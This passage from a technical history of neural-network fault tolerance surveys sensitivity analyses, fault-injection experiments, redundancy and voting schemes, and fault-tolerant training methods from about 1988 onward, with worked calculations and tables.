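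So the network fails about a tenth as often as Dzwonczyk thought, but his worry about error propagation was partly justified, because once the damaged unit gives a wrong output, the later layers usually fail to contain the error. He suggested training the output units to use an error-correcting code. If the code could correct any two wrong outputs, the failure probability would fall from about 0.02 to 0.004.

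He also blamed full connectivity, because it lets an error in one unit affect many others, and proposed sparse wiring instead. His sparse network has three layers of 100 units and an output layer of 10. Each unit has ten inputs, and he arranged the connections so that an error in one first-layer unit can reach any third-layer unit by only one route. He calculated a failure probability of 0.001 for this network, which looks about two hundred times lower than 0.21.

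The figure for the sparse network is also wrong, but it is too low rather than too high. An error can reach an output unit through any of its ten inputs, and he counted only one. He also kept the value of 0.025 for the damaged unit, although his own simulation gives 0.081 for a unit with ten inputs. For an input on which the damaged unit errs, it causes errors in an average of 1.6 of the ten units it feeds, and those cause errors in an average of 2.6 of the 100 units in the third layer. The chance that at least one output unit errs is then about 30%, depending slightly on the wiring.

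| Network | Dzwonczyk's figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, damaged unit has 100 inputs | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Sparse, damaged unit has 100 inputs | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Sparse, damaged unit has 10 inputs | not calculated | 0.025 |

Sparse wiring limits the spread of errors better, since the outputs survive about 70% of them, compared with about 20% in the full network. But each weight matters more in a unit with few inputs, and in this example that cancels the benefit. The sparse network also has only about 3,100 weights, compared with 21,000 in the full network, a difference the table leaves out. If every weight is equally likely to break, the sparse network will have about a seventh as many faults. However, it can't compute everything the full network can, and Dzwonczyk accepted that a sparse design would need more units to do the same job.

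Researchers at the Polytechnic University of Milan also studied the effect of one faulty unit in a larger network. Alippi, Piuri and Sami (1995), in *Sensitivity to errors in artificial neural networks*, used a geometric model to estimate the probability that an error in a single unit changes that unit's classification and then the whole network's. Because protecting every part of a chip is rarely practical, they applied these probabilities to a particular digital design to find the parts whose errors were most likely to reach the output. They had presented the approach a year earlier in *The issue of error sensitivity in neural networks*. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2006), in *Computation of Madalines' Sensitivity to Input and Weight Perturbations*, later returned to whole Madalines and also defined sensitivity as a probability of wrong output.

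### Networks with smooth units

Networks trained by backpropagation, such as NETtalk, use smooth activation functions, so a small change in a weight causes a small change in the output instead of occasionally reversing it. This allows a different method. If $y$ is the output for a given input, then for small changes $\Delta w_i$ in the weights,

$$\Delta y \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial w_i}\,\Delta w_i.$$

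Each derivative measures how strongly the output responds to one weight, and backpropagation computes derivatives of this kind during training anyway. If the changes are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the output is about

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial w_i}\right)^2}.$$

For example, if a unit has 100 inputs of ±1 and every weight has an error of about 0.01, the error in the sum is about 0.1. With Piuri's S-shaped activation function, this error changes the output by about 0.04 when the sum is 1, on the steep part of the curve, but by only about 0.001 when the sum is 5, on the flat part.

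Choi and Choi (1992), in *Sensitivity analysis of multilayer perceptron with differentiable activation functions*, derived formulas for the sensitivity of multilayer networks, first for one input and then for any set of inputs. Their formulas apply to the actual weights of a particular network, unlike the Madaline calculations. They began by observing that many different sets of weights can compute nearly the same function but differ in sensitivity, so a designer could choose the least sensitive set. Their earlier paper, *Sensitivity analysis of weights in multi-layer perceptron realizing continuous mappings* (1990), had proposed a sensitivity measure averaged over random errors for making this choice. Later researchers built related measures into training as penalties derived from weight noise.

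They treated additive errors, which are the same size for every weight, separately from multiplicative errors, which are proportional to the weight. The type of error can change which network is more tolerant. In the earlier example, an output unit receives a signal of 1 from each of ten hidden units, through either ten weights of 1 or one weight of 10 and nine zeros. Independent additive errors of 0.05 in every weight disturb both sums by about 0.16, because the zero weights pick up errors too. Independent multiplicative errors of 5% disturb the first sum by about 0.16 and the second by 0.5. Spreading the weight over many connections therefore helps against multiplicative noise and lost weights, but not against additive noise.

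Choi and Choi's formulas agreed well with their simulations for small changes in the weights, but losing a weight is often a larger change. Suppose a unit's sum is 5 and one weight contributes all of it. The slope of Piuri's function there is 0.013, so the first-order formula predicts that losing the weight will lower the output by 0.07. In fact the output falls from 0.99 to 0. The formula badly underestimates a large fault like this because it uses the slope from the flat part of the curve, which protects the unit from noise.

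### Piché's error variances

Stephen Piché, also at Stanford, wanted results that did not depend on a particular network. In *Robustness of feedforward neural networks* (1992), he assumed that the inputs, the weights and the errors in both are random, and derived the variance of the output error for networks of threshold, smooth or linear units. (A linear unit outputs its sum unchanged.) He found that the error grows at every layer, and concluded that such networks are "not inherently robust".

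This happens even in linear units, which have no thresholds, because each layer passes on the error it receives and adds some of its own. The noise-to-signal ratio is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the correct signal. Alippi and Briozzo (1998), in *Accuracy vs. Precision in Digital VLSI Architectures for Signal Processing*, showed that if the errors are independent and small, the ratio at the output of a linear unit is nearly the sum of the ratios for its inputs and its weights. With weight errors of 10%, the ratio rises by 0.01 per layer, so after three layers it is 0.03 and the typical error is about 17% of the typical signal.

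Weight errors affect threshold units much more than linear units. A wrong output from a threshold unit is off by 2, for a squared error of 4, so a unit that is wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs has a noise-to-signal ratio of $4p$. With 10% noise on the weights, the ratio is 0.13 after one layer, compared with 0.01 for a linear unit. Reducing it to 0.01 would require cutting the weight errors from 10% to 0.8%.

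In *The selection of weight accuracies for Madalines* (1995), Piché used this kind of analysis to calculate how precise a chip's weights must be. His formulas agreed closely with simulations, and a threshold network needed more accurate weights than a smooth one for the same output error. That comparison is probably more useful to an engineer than the general conclusion about robustness. An error that grows in every layer is not necessarily serious, especially in the shallow networks of the time. An error of 17% after three layers may be tolerable in a classifier but not in a robot arm.

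### Random weights and real networks

The agreement with simulations shows that the algebra is right for the simulated networks. Whether it holds for a trained network in real hardware depends on the assumptions, and critics found several that often fail. *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Perceptron* objects that Piché's model does not match real networks closely and puts severe limits on the size of the errors it covers. The paper offers a more general formula for networks of smooth units. Alippi and Briozzo objected to the assumption that every unit has a very large number of inputs. Earlier analyses needed this to treat sums and errors as following a bell curve, but many signal-processing networks are small. One of their test cases had just five hidden units, which all processed the same input, so the signals reaching the output unit were strongly dependent on one another.

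Weight errors may also be dependent. If a chip warms up and all its weights shrink by 10%, the weight vector gets shorter without changing direction, and a threshold unit makes no errors. The formula for independent noise would predict an error rate of 3.2%. But errors that all push a sum in the same direction, as in the NETtalk calculation, do far more damage than independent ones.

The assumption of random weights is the hardest one to judge. Training fits the weights to a task, and a few of them may be much larger than the rest. The angle formula can handle this if the weights are known. If a unit loses a weight whose magnitude is 80% of the length of the weight vector, the plane turns by 53° and the unit misclassifies about 30% of its inputs by this estimate. An average over random weights hides such cases. Dzwonczyk acknowledged that the distribution of weights in trained networks needed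 further study, and his thesis contains no tests on a trained network. Researchers now sometimes check such calculations on both random and trained networks, as in *Rounding Error Analysis of Neural Networks*, which derives worst-case bounds on the effect of rounding and sharper probabilistic bounds.

The share $\varphi/\pi$ is an average over all possible inputs, but a user cares about only a few of them. According to Widrow and Lehr, an Adaline can learn to classify about two random patterns per weight, so a unit with 100 weights can learn about 200 of its roughly $10^{30}$ possible inputs. If training leaves all 200 patterns far from the plane, the unit will still classify them correctly after a fault turns the plane slightly. If training leaves many of them close to the plane, the same fault could make the unit misclassify a far larger share of them than $\varphi/\pi$.

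Requiring no errors is much stricter than limiting the average error. *Stability of Multilayered Neural Networks*, a numerical study by two researchers at Bariloche in Argentina, measured how far a network's weights could change before its outputs did. With no output errors allowed, the tolerable change shrank towards zero as the number of inputs grew, because with more inputs it is more likely that one lies almost exactly on the plane, where the slightest change in the weights can reverse the answer. When a fixed share of the outputs could be wrong, the weights could still change somewhat, even in large networks.

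## Fault experiments and the cost of redundancy, 1988 to 2001

Around 1990, several groups trained small networks on simple tasks and then broke them one part at a time. Some networks worked almost as well as before, while others lost everything they had learned after a single fault. The results depended on the task, which parts the researchers broke and how they counted errors. *Fault-tolerance characteristics of neural networks* showed that even networks that compute the same function can differ significantly in reliability when hardware faults corrupt their stored weights and thresholds.

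### Faults where they hurt most

Carter and colleagues tested a CMAC (Cerebellar Model Arithmetic Computer), a network that works much like a lookup table and is used for tasks such as controlling robot arms. Each input switches on a fixed number $C$ of weights, and the network outputs their sum. Nearby inputs share most of their weights, so what the network learns at one input carries over to its neighbors. Raising $C$ spreads each output over more weights, which should make the network more tolerant of faults if the argument from distributed representation is right.

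The network had 250 weights and learned one cycle of a sine wave, with $C$ set to 4, 8 or 16. The researchers removed the largest weights first and saturated the smallest first. This rule was harsh but not the worst possible, because they never placed two faults among the weights that serve the same input. A larger $C$ reduced the RMS error from lost weights, however many they removed, but increased the error from saturated weights.

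A simplified calculation gives both trends. Suppose the sine wave has a height of 1, so that at its peak each of the $C$ active weights holds about $1/C$. Each weight serves $C$ neighboring inputs out of roughly 250. Losing a weight at the peak causes an error of $1/C$ on those inputs, but if a weight near zero sticks at a hardware limit of 1, the error is 1 on each of them, whatever the value of $C$:

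| $C$ | Error where a weight is lost | RMS error, one lost weight | RMS error, one saturated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.032 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.016 | 0.25 |

Spreading the answer over four times as many weights halves the damage from a lost weight but doubles the damage from a saturated one. The doubling occurs only if the hardware limit stays at 1. Weights of only 1/16 each don't need that much range, and if a designer lowered the limit in proportion to $1/C$, spreading the answer would reduce the damage from both kinds of fault.

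The effect of losing a weight also depended on the shape of the function. To reproduce a sudden step, the CMAC needed some very large weights near it, and losing one of them moved the step or split it in two. A classifier has to make a step wherever one class borders another, so Carter and colleagues suggested that classifiers might be safer with a small $C$, which confines the damage to fewer inputs. In preliminary experiments, however, networks with a small $C$ learned functions with steps much more slowly.

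### One lost weight in a multilayer network

Segee ran similar tests on multilayer perceptrons, the ordinary feedforward networks that have hidden layers and are trained by backpropagation. His main test network had one input, 100 hidden units and one output. He trained it to approximate the sine function between −6 and 6, presenting 30 evenly spaced examples 100,000 times. He used three versions of backpropagation and then set each weight to zero in turn.

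A device that always outputs zero has an RMS error of 0.707 on the sine function, which is the RMS value of the sine itself. Losing the single most damaging weight out of 200 raised the network's error by about 1.4 with the best training method and by about 2 and 2.8 with the other two, so the damaged network was less accurate than a device that always outputs zero. When Segee kept removing the next most damaging weight, the error grew to many times the sine's RMS value within a few removals, and eventually to more than twenty times.

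A hidden unit in this kind of network outputs a value between 0 and 1, so a fault in one unit's weights can change the network's output by at most the size of that unit's outgoing weight. If one loss raises the RMS error by 2.8, some outgoing weight must be at least 2.8, even though the correct output never exceeds 1. Other hidden units must be cancelling most of that unit's contribution. Segee described the general case, in which two units contribute large and opposite values that nearly cancel, so losing either one leaves the other's contribution uncancelled.

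Smaller weight changes did proportionally less damage. Changing a weight by 10% in either direction increased the network's error by about a tenth as much as losing the weight. For the most damaging weights, the increase was still 0.14 to 0.28, or 20% to 40% of the sine's RMS value.

Longer training did not improve fault tolerance. Segee started one network from weights chosen by hand to spread the hidden units evenly over the input range. It tolerated faults slightly better than a network that started from random weights, but the difference shrank with longer training. He concluded that backpropagation tends to reduce a network's existing fault tolerance. A likely reason is that the last improvements in accuracy come from finer cancellation between large contributions.

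### Networks made of local bumps

A radial basis function network gave very different results on the same task. Each hidden unit responds only to inputs near its own center $c$, with a bump-shaped output $e^{-(x-c)^2/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the width. The network's output is a weighted sum of these bumps. Segee spaced 100 units evenly over the input range, gave each a width of 1 and trained only the weights.

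The error never rose above 0.707, however many weights he removed, even though he always removed the most damaging one next. Doubling the number of units to 200 roughly halved the size of the weights and the damage from losing any one of them. It also doubled the number of weights that had to be removed to reach a given error, a pattern that held from 16 to 512 units. The bump network also learned faster, settling after about 500 passes through the examples, compared with about 50,000 for the perceptron.

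However, bumps do not guarantee fault tolerance. When they had a width of 4 instead of 1, the network still learned the sine reasonably well, but losing one weight essentially ruined the fit. According to Segee, a wide bump is too smooth to contain much of the sine's frequency, so the network has to use large weights and cancel the other frequencies.

His explanation also gives a fairly accurate prediction. If evenly spaced bumps have weights that follow a sine wave, their sum is a sine wave too, multiplied by the strength of the bump at that frequency. For $\sin x$, this strength is

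$$\sigma\sqrt{\pi}\,e^{-\sigma^2/4},$$

which is 1.38 for a width of 1 and 0.13 for a width of 4. The wide bumps therefore need weights about 10.6 times as large, and Segee observed an increase of roughly ten times. (His thesis prints the exponent as $-\sigma^2/2$, which would predict a factor of about 450.) With 100 bumps, the largest weight comes to about 0.09 for narrow bumps and 0.93 for wide ones. Losing a wide bump at its peak thus removes almost the full height of the sine wave.

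The important difference is whether the units' contributions add up or cancel. Narrow bumps near a peak of the sine all raise the output, so removing some of them lowers the peak. The perceptron's units each affect a large part of the input range, so their contributions have to cancel almost everywhere. But all of this evidence comes from one smooth function with one input, and Segee listed other tasks and multi-input networks as future work.

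### Unused units are not spare parts

In *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, Segee and Carter (1991) removed units from networks to test whether having far more weights than necessary protects a network against faults. They trained pairs of networks from identical starting weights on one cycle of a sine wave. One network in each pair kept all its units, and the other lost its least useful unit after every 500 passes through the examples.

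In the main example, pruning reduced the network from 180 weights to 62, and the full and pruned networks were about equally intolerant of losing a single weight. Pruning had removed almost all the weights smaller than about 0.3, and nearly every remaining weight had a close counterpart in the full network. The 118 removed weights had contributed very little, so they could not have compensated for the failure of an important weight. The pruned network may be more reliable in hardware, because it will have about a third as many faults if every weight is equally likely to break.

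(The printed conclusion of this paper reads that multilayer networks "are inherently fault tolerant". A "not" has evidently dropped out, since the next sentence points out that losing one weight is often enough to disrupt the learned function completely.)

Results in pattern recognition were similar, with some complications. In *Relations between fault tolerance and internal representations for multi-layer perceptrons*, Emmerson and Damper (1992) found that networks with more hidden units resisted damage better, but that this depended on how they measured performance. In *Determining and improving the fault tolerance of multilayer perceptrons* (1993), they rejected their original hypothesis that larger hidden layers would significantly improve fault tolerance. Excess hidden units even seemed to be a liability. A network with no hidden layer was much less tolerant than any of the multilayer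 networks, including one with fewer weights, so the number of weights was a poor guide to fault tolerance. Ordinary training had not used the excess units to improve fault tolerance, but Emmerson and Damper could do so with a simple extra technique they called augmentation.

*The Faulty Behavior of Feedforward Neural Networks* (1997) examined networks of threshold units and found that larger ones tolerated the same percentage of faulty connections less well. It also found that weights stuck at the maximum value did the most damage and weights stuck at zero the least, with mixtures of the two in between.

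In the subtitle of *Fault tolerance in artificial neural networks*, Bolt (1992) asked whether neural networks are inherently fault tolerant. According to Segee, Bolt had argued that sparse wiring might help, because a fault would leave most of the network unaffected. Segee thought it unclear whether this works, and added that the calculation would first have to be well distributed over the network.

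### Splitting the work on purpose

A designer can also add redundancy after training. Segee described three ways to do this: splitting a critical weight into several parallel weights, splitting a whole unit, or copying the entire network and averaging the outputs. None of these changes what the healthy network computes. If ten parallel weights replace one, losing one of them does a tenth of the damage that losing the original would have done.

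One objection to splitting a weight into ten is that faults become ten times as frequent. If each weight fails with a small probability $p$ and losing the original weight causes an error of $D$, the expected error is $pD$ before the split and $10p \times D/10 = pD$ after it. Segee replied that the objection is valid only if all faults are equally harmful. When a few weights are much more critical than the rest, splitting just those few adds little hardware and removes the worst cases. Splitting also reduces the expected squared error from $pD^2$ to $pD^2/10$, and ten small errors may not change a classifier's answer where one large error would have.

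Splitting does not help much if the parts can get stuck at full output. Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, pointed out that a hidden unit in an analog chip may stick at one of the supply voltages instead of outputting zero. Its output is then large for every input, which can be much worse than losing the unit's normal contribution.

To solve this, they limited how much any unit can contribute. They used bump-shaped units, greatly increased their number and placed several at the same location, so that each supplied a small, equal fraction of the output. A silent or stuck unit then changes the output by no more than that fraction. If no fault may shift the output by more than 5% of its peak value, the network needs at least 20 units at the location of the peak.

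### A problem with many equivalent answers

The most favorable results came from a different kind of network. Protzel, Palumbo and Arras, in *Fault-Tolerance of a Neural Network Solving the Traveling Salesman Problem*, studied a network based on a method by Hopfield and Tank. The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For $n$ cities, the method uses an $n \times n$ grid of units, where the unit in row $i$ and column $j$ switches on if city $i$ is the $j$th stop. The units inhibit and excite one another until the network settles into a pattern that represents a tour.

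Protzel and colleagues injected up to 13 simultaneous faults into networks for 10, 20 and 30 cities, holding parts at 0 or 1. After more than 4,000 simulation runs, they reported "extreme fault-tolerance", especially when the parts were stuck at 0. They called the result surprising and suggested that the redundancy of the problem representation might explain it.

Counting the possible tours makes this explanation plausible. A round trip can start at any city and run in either direction, so a tour of 10 cities has 20 equivalent patterns on the grid. A unit stuck at 0 rules out only the two patterns that need it. With 13 randomly chosen units stuck at 0, about 23% of the patterns survive on average, which leaves between four and five ways to represent the shortest tour.

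A single unit stuck at 1 also does little harm, since it only fixes one city's position and leaves two patterns for every tour. But two units stuck at 1 make a valid tour impossible if they are in the same row or column, as 18% of random pairs are on a 10-by-10 grid. Other pairs force two cities to be a fixed number of stops apart, which may exclude the shortest tour. Koyanagi and Tohma (1992), in *Fault tolerant neural networks in optimization problems*, also found that a five-city network tolerated the two kinds of fault unequally, and proposed a way to reduce the difference.

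*Performance and fault-tolerance of neural networks for optimization* (Protzel, Palumbo and Arras, 1993) extended the experiments to the assignment problem, where the goal is to find the best way to match two sets of items, such as workers and jobs. A matching has no starting point or direction, so the counting argument above does not apply to it.

Feedback alone does not guarantee such results. *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories* concluded that the tolerance of memories with Hopfield's wiring was very sensitive to the type of fault and to the stored information. Hopfield's test had removed connections at random, which is one of the milder faults.

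### Why two copies are not enough

Dhananjay Phatak and Israel Koren measured how much redundancy a feedforward classifier needs to survive any single fault. In *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets* (1995), they started with a trained network and replicated its hidden units, with all their connections, as many times as necessary. They called each copy of the hidden layer a group, and all the groups fed the same output units. They considered permanent faults, in which a weight or unit is stuck at zero or at an extreme value.

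The method needs no separate voting circuit because an output unit already adds up its inputs. Suppose that the correct answer for some input is positive and an output unit in the original network has a total of $s > 0$. With $g$ groups and a bias multiplied by $g$, the total becomes $gs$, which has the same sign, so the fault-free network's answers do not change.

Phatak and Koren proved that at least three groups are necessary if any connection into an output unit is essential, meaning that the network gives a wrong answer without it. Let this connection contribute $c$ to the total $s$. Removing it from the original network leaves $s - c$, and since this changes the answer, $c$ must be greater than $s$.

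Now replicate the hidden layer once, so that the healthy total is $2s$, and let the connection fail in one of the two groups. If its weight sticks at the extreme value of the opposite sign, its contribution changes from $c$ to $-c$ or something even lower. The total is then at most

$$2s - 2c = 2(s - c),$$

which is negative because $c > s$. The output unit gives the wrong answer, so two groups cannot provide complete tolerance.

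Three groups are sometimes enough, because $3s - 2c$ is positive as long as $c$ is less than $1.5s$. In general, surviving a reversed contribution requires more than $2c/s$ groups, and surviving a lost one requires more than $c/s$:

| Contribution $c$ compared with total $s$ | Groups to survive losing the connection | Groups to survive reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 | 3 |
| 1.6 times | 2 | 4 |
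| 2 times | 3 | 5 |
| 4 times | 5 | 9 |
| 10 times | 11 | 21 |

These figures are the best case for a weight stuck at the opposite extreme. If the hardware allows values much larger than the weight's normal size, the change is larger than $2c$ and the network needs even more groups.

Training often makes the ratio large. A classifier is correct whenever its total has the right sign, so for some inputs the positive and negative contributions may nearly cancel and leave $s$ close to zero. A single input near a class boundary can therefore determine how many copies the whole network needs. Segee's perceptrons depended on similar cancellation.

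Phatak and Koren's experiments confirmed that complete fault tolerance requires a lot of redundancy. The number of groups needed depended on the problem and was usually much higher than the minimum of three.

### Adding and voting

Triple modular redundancy handles the same fault with less redundancy. For an input with $s = 1$ and an essential connection with $c = 4$, reversing the connection changes the faulty copy's total from 1 to −7. An output unit that adds the three totals gets $1 + 1 - 7 = -5$, which gives the wrong answer. If each copy first thresholds its own total, the three outputs are yes, yes and no, and the majority is right.

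The vote works because a faulty copy counts only once, however large its error, whereas in a sum a large enough error can outweigh several other copies. Clay and Sequin placed a similar limit on each hidden unit, but the vote limits the copy's final decision. Phatak and Koren concluded that for most networks, three complete copies and a majority vote are the best way to achieve complete tolerance of single faults.

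The guarantee does not cover the voting circuit, as von Neumann had already recognized. A summing output unit has the same weakness, because adding hidden units cannot correct its failure. Voting also requires discrete outputs, but a network that approximates a function can use the median of three outputs instead. Suppose one copy of Segee's least tolerant perceptron develops an error of 2.8 and the other two stay accurate. Averaging the three outputs, as in the simplest form of his network redundancy, still leaves an error of 0.93, which is more than the RMS value of the sine. Taking the median removes the error almost completely.

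### How 99% tolerance can still be no guarantee

Phatak and Koren's experiments suggested that complete fault tolerance requires a lot of redundancy, but they also showed that the networks had good partial tolerance before any replication. The first replication improved partial tolerance the most, and later ones added less.

A network with a high fault-tolerance score can still fail in many cases. If a network has 700 connections, each of which can stick at three values, and is tested on 100 inputs, there are 210,000 combinations of a fault and an input for each output unit. The network is 99% tolerant if the output is wrong in 2,100 of these combinations, but completely tolerant only if it is wrong in none of them.

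The percentage also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A score of 99% could mean that every fault spoils 1% of the outputs, which a listener might not notice in synthesized speech. It could also mean that 1% of the faults spoil every output and the rest are harmless. In a network with NETtalk's 18,629 weights, that would be about 186 critical weights. The owner of a text reader can infer from a high average that a random fault will probably do little damage, but the designer of a flight controller can't infer from it that no single fault can cause a disaster.

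The results of Segee and of Phatak and Koren therefore conflict less than they seem to. Segee looked for the most damaging weight and measured the exact size of the error, while Phatak and Koren averaged over all faults and counted only changes of answer. Segee also tested function approximators, whose outputs show small disturbances that would leave the answers of Phatak and Koren's classifiers unchanged.

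Testing every possible fault takes too long for a large network, so Phatak and Koren also tested a small random fraction of the connections. Their estimates of partial tolerance came very close to the results of exhaustive tests. For a fixed fraction, the estimates became more accurate as the networks grew.

Ordinary sampling theory explains why, since the precision of an average depends mainly on the number of connections sampled, and 5% of a large network is a larger sample than 5% of a small one. If individual connections' scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a 5% sample of 200 connections contains 10 and gives an average with a typical error of about 1.5 points. The typical error falls to 0.16 points for a network of 18,629 connections, where 5% is about 931.

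A 5% sample of connections is almost useless for establishing complete tolerance. If exactly one connection is critical, the sample will miss it 95% of the time, whatever the size of the network. With three critical connections, the chance of finding at least one is still only about 14%.

### Weights, units and chips

Piuri ran one of the broader sets of simulations, covering many networks of different sizes and shapes. All of them sorted patterns into the same six classes, and most had three layers, though some had five. He added errors to single connections and to the outputs of whole units. Fixing the values instead of adding errors gave practically identical results.

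In Piuri's experiments, errors in one randomly chosen connection, or in a few connections at once, had very little effect. An error in a single unit often caused many wrong classifications. The output layer was the most vulnerable because each class had only one output unit. The small effect of connection faults does not necessarily contradict Segee's result, since Piuri tested random connections in a classifier and Segee searched for the worst one in a function approximator.

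Adding units reduced the error after a unit fault only up to a point. The error was high in networks close to the minimum size for the task, and it rose again in the largest networks. Piuri attributed this rise to the sensitivity of highly redundant structures. The five-layer networks gave broadly similar results, but a fault in the first layer did more damage than in a three-layer network with about as many units in total, because fewer units shared that layer's work and the error passed through more layers.

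He then retrained the damaged networks. This made connection faults almost harmless, but some error usually remained after unit faults. Networks recovered less well if their original training had stopped early, while they were still making some mistakes. A broken output unit was again the worst case, because changing other weights cannot replace the unit that produces the answer.

Piuri also worked out when retraining can remove an error completely. Suppose one of a layer's $H$ units dies, and the next layer must receive the same sums as before for $P$ input patterns. Each unit in the next layer then has $H - 1$ weights to adjust and $P$ equations to satisfy. With ten units and six patterns, there are nine weights for six equations, so a solution normally exists. With 100 patterns there usually isn't one, unless many of the equations repeat one another. Changing weights in later layers may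 still reduce the remaining error, but the equations become too complicated to solve except in very simple networks, so Piuri recommended simulation instead.

Fault tolerance also depends on how the chip carries out the computation. Piuri compared several digital designs. In one, the processors for a layer pass incoming signals along a chain, so a faulty link can send wrong signals to the whole layer. In another, each unit has its own row in a grid of processors. Several faults in the same row then amount to one faulty unit, and no single processor or link is critical. The same trained network could be fairly safe on the second chip and fail completely on the first. *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning* examined a character-recognition network and predicted that some chip designs would not be tolerant enough because weights in volatile memory gradually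 decay.

Piuri concluded that neural networks are not completely fault tolerant by nature and that no learning method can make them so for every realistic fault. He also rejected Phatak and Koren's earlier proposal to spread the work over many more units, because he thought it would need too many units to build in hardware. His design procedure begins with the largest output error the application can accept. The designer works out which network errors the chip's likely faults would cause, and how often, and simulates them in the trained network. If the resulting output error is too large, the designer first looks for a training method that improves fault tolerance, and adds protective hardware only as a last resort.

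## Training networks to withstand faults, 1990 to 2026

Researchers had been developing better training methods for about ten years when Piuri recommended looking for one. Unlike ordinary backpropagation, these methods either damage the network during training or penalize it for depending too heavily on any one part.

### Switching units off at random

In 1990, Sequin and Clay proposed a training procedure that Segee later tested on his own networks. For each training example, the program disables a fixed number of hidden units chosen at random. It adjusts the remaining weights to reduce the damaged network's error, then switches the units back on before the next example. If one unit has become critical, the error is large whenever that unit is missing, and training changes the other weights to compensate.

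Segee trained his sine-wave networks with 1, 5, 10 or 20 of their 100 hidden units switched off at a time. After training with 20 units off, losing the worst single weight raised the perceptron's error by at most about a tenth as much as after ordinary training. The damage was still noticeable, however, and the fault-free network had become less accurate. Training with even one unit off at a time significantly reduced the accuracy the perceptron could reach.

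The radial basis function network did much better. Training with one unit off hardly affected its accuracy without faults. After training with 20 units off, it lost some accuracy, but removing the weight whose absence did the most damage raised the error by almost nothing. Segee could remove nearly 10% of the weights, each time choosing the one whose removal would do the most damage, with essentially no further loss of accuracy. Removing some of the larger weights even made the network more accurate.

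A simplified calculation shows how damage can improve a network. Suppose 100 identical units together have to produce an output of 1, and training always switches off 20 of them. The other 80 learn to produce the whole output, so each contributes 1/80. When all 100 are working, the output is 1.25, and each of the first 20 units lost brings it closer to 1. Segee's measurements fit this explanation: reducing any one weight by 10% improved the network's accuracy, and increasing it by 10% made it worse. Some of the fault tolerance therefore came from making the healthy network less accurate than it could have been.

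### Training against the worst fault

Random faults mainly reduce the average damage. In *Maximally fault tolerant neural networks* (1992), Neti, Schneider and Young made the worst fault the target of training instead. Sum (2007), in *Towards an objective function based framework for fault tolerant learning*, gives their formulation. Let $E_i(w)$ be the mean squared error on the training examples when the network has weights $w$ and fault $i$. Training then looks for the weights that solve

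$$\min_w \max_i E_i(w).$$

This is a constrained optimization problem of finding the smallest limit $L$ for which some set of weights $w$ satisfies $E_i(w) \le L$ for every fault $i$. Deodhare and colleagues later used a stricter version that takes the maximum over the training examples as well as the faults. This version addresses Carter's worry that a small average error can hide a severe local one.

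This method requires a lot of computation because the number of constraints grows very quickly once several units can fail together. Sum describes two later formulations that replaced the maximum with an average over all the faults and added it to the fault-free network's error. An average is easier to minimize, but it can hide a critical unit. Both formulations also required a lot of computation when several units could fail at once. Sequin and Clay's procedure avoids most of this computation because it tries only one random set of faults per training example.

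### What weight noise adds to the error

Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalization and Learning Trajectory*, found that inaccurate weights could help learning, although designers of analog chips had long assumed they would make it worse. During training, they changed every weight by a random percentage of its size, up to 40% in either direction at the highest noise level they studied in detail. They reduced the noise smoothly to 1% as the network approached a solution.

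Their analysis begins with the error that a noisy network makes on average. Take one training example with target $t$ and a network with a single output $y$, and let the training error be $\frac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$. Noise changes each weight from $w_i$ to $w_i(1+\delta_i)$, where the $\delta_i$ are independent and have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. To second order, the output becomes

$$y + \sum_i w_i\delta_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial w_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_iw_j\delta_i\delta_j\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}.$$

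Substituting this into the training error and averaging over the noise gives

$$\frac{1}{2}(y-t)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial w_i}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}(y-t)\sum_i w_i^2\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial w_i^2}.$$

The first term is the ordinary error. The last term contains $y-t$, so it vanishes as the fit becomes exact. The middle term remains even when the network fits the examples perfectly, and it penalizes solutions in which a small percentage change in one weight greatly changes the output.

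For a linear output unit, $w_i\,\partial y/\partial w_i$ is the contribution of weight $i$ to the output. In the earlier example with ten hidden units that all send a signal of 1, ten weights of 1 give a sum of squared contributions of 10, while one weight of 10 and nine zeros give 100. The penalty therefore favors spreading the output evenly across the weights. It also discourages large contributions that cancel, like those in Segee's perceptrons. Contributions of 5 and −4 produce the same output as a single contribution of 1, but their penalty is 41 times as large.

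Murray and Edwards also predicted that the penalty would tend to push hidden units firmly on or off, because the derivatives for the weights leading into a hidden unit are small when the unit is on the flat part of its activation function. Such units mask small disturbances, as Piuri's did.

They tested the method on networks that decided whether a small section of a face photograph showed an eye, and on networks that recognized the 26 letters of the alphabet. They trained 35 networks for each task and noise level, then removed up to 25% of the weights at random. The networks trained with noise tolerated the losses better. On new faces, the eye detector's accuracy rose from 67.9% without noise to 75.4% at the 40% noise level. In the letter task, moderate noise also shortened training.

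These experiments are better evidence for tolerance of lost weights than the formula is. Murray and Edwards acknowledged that their expansion is not quantitatively valid at the 40% level, and losing a weight changes it by 100%. But they removed weights at random and measured accuracy, so their results are weak evidence about the most damaging fault.

### Noise on the inputs

Other researchers were adding noise to the training inputs instead, to help networks generalize to new examples. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that small input noise of variance $\eta^2$ has the same effect as adding the penalty

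$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

averaged over the inputs. (Tikhonov regularization is a general method of favoring smooth functions by penalizing their derivatives.) This penalty makes the output less sensitive to the inputs, whereas Murray and Edwards's makes it less sensitive to the weights.

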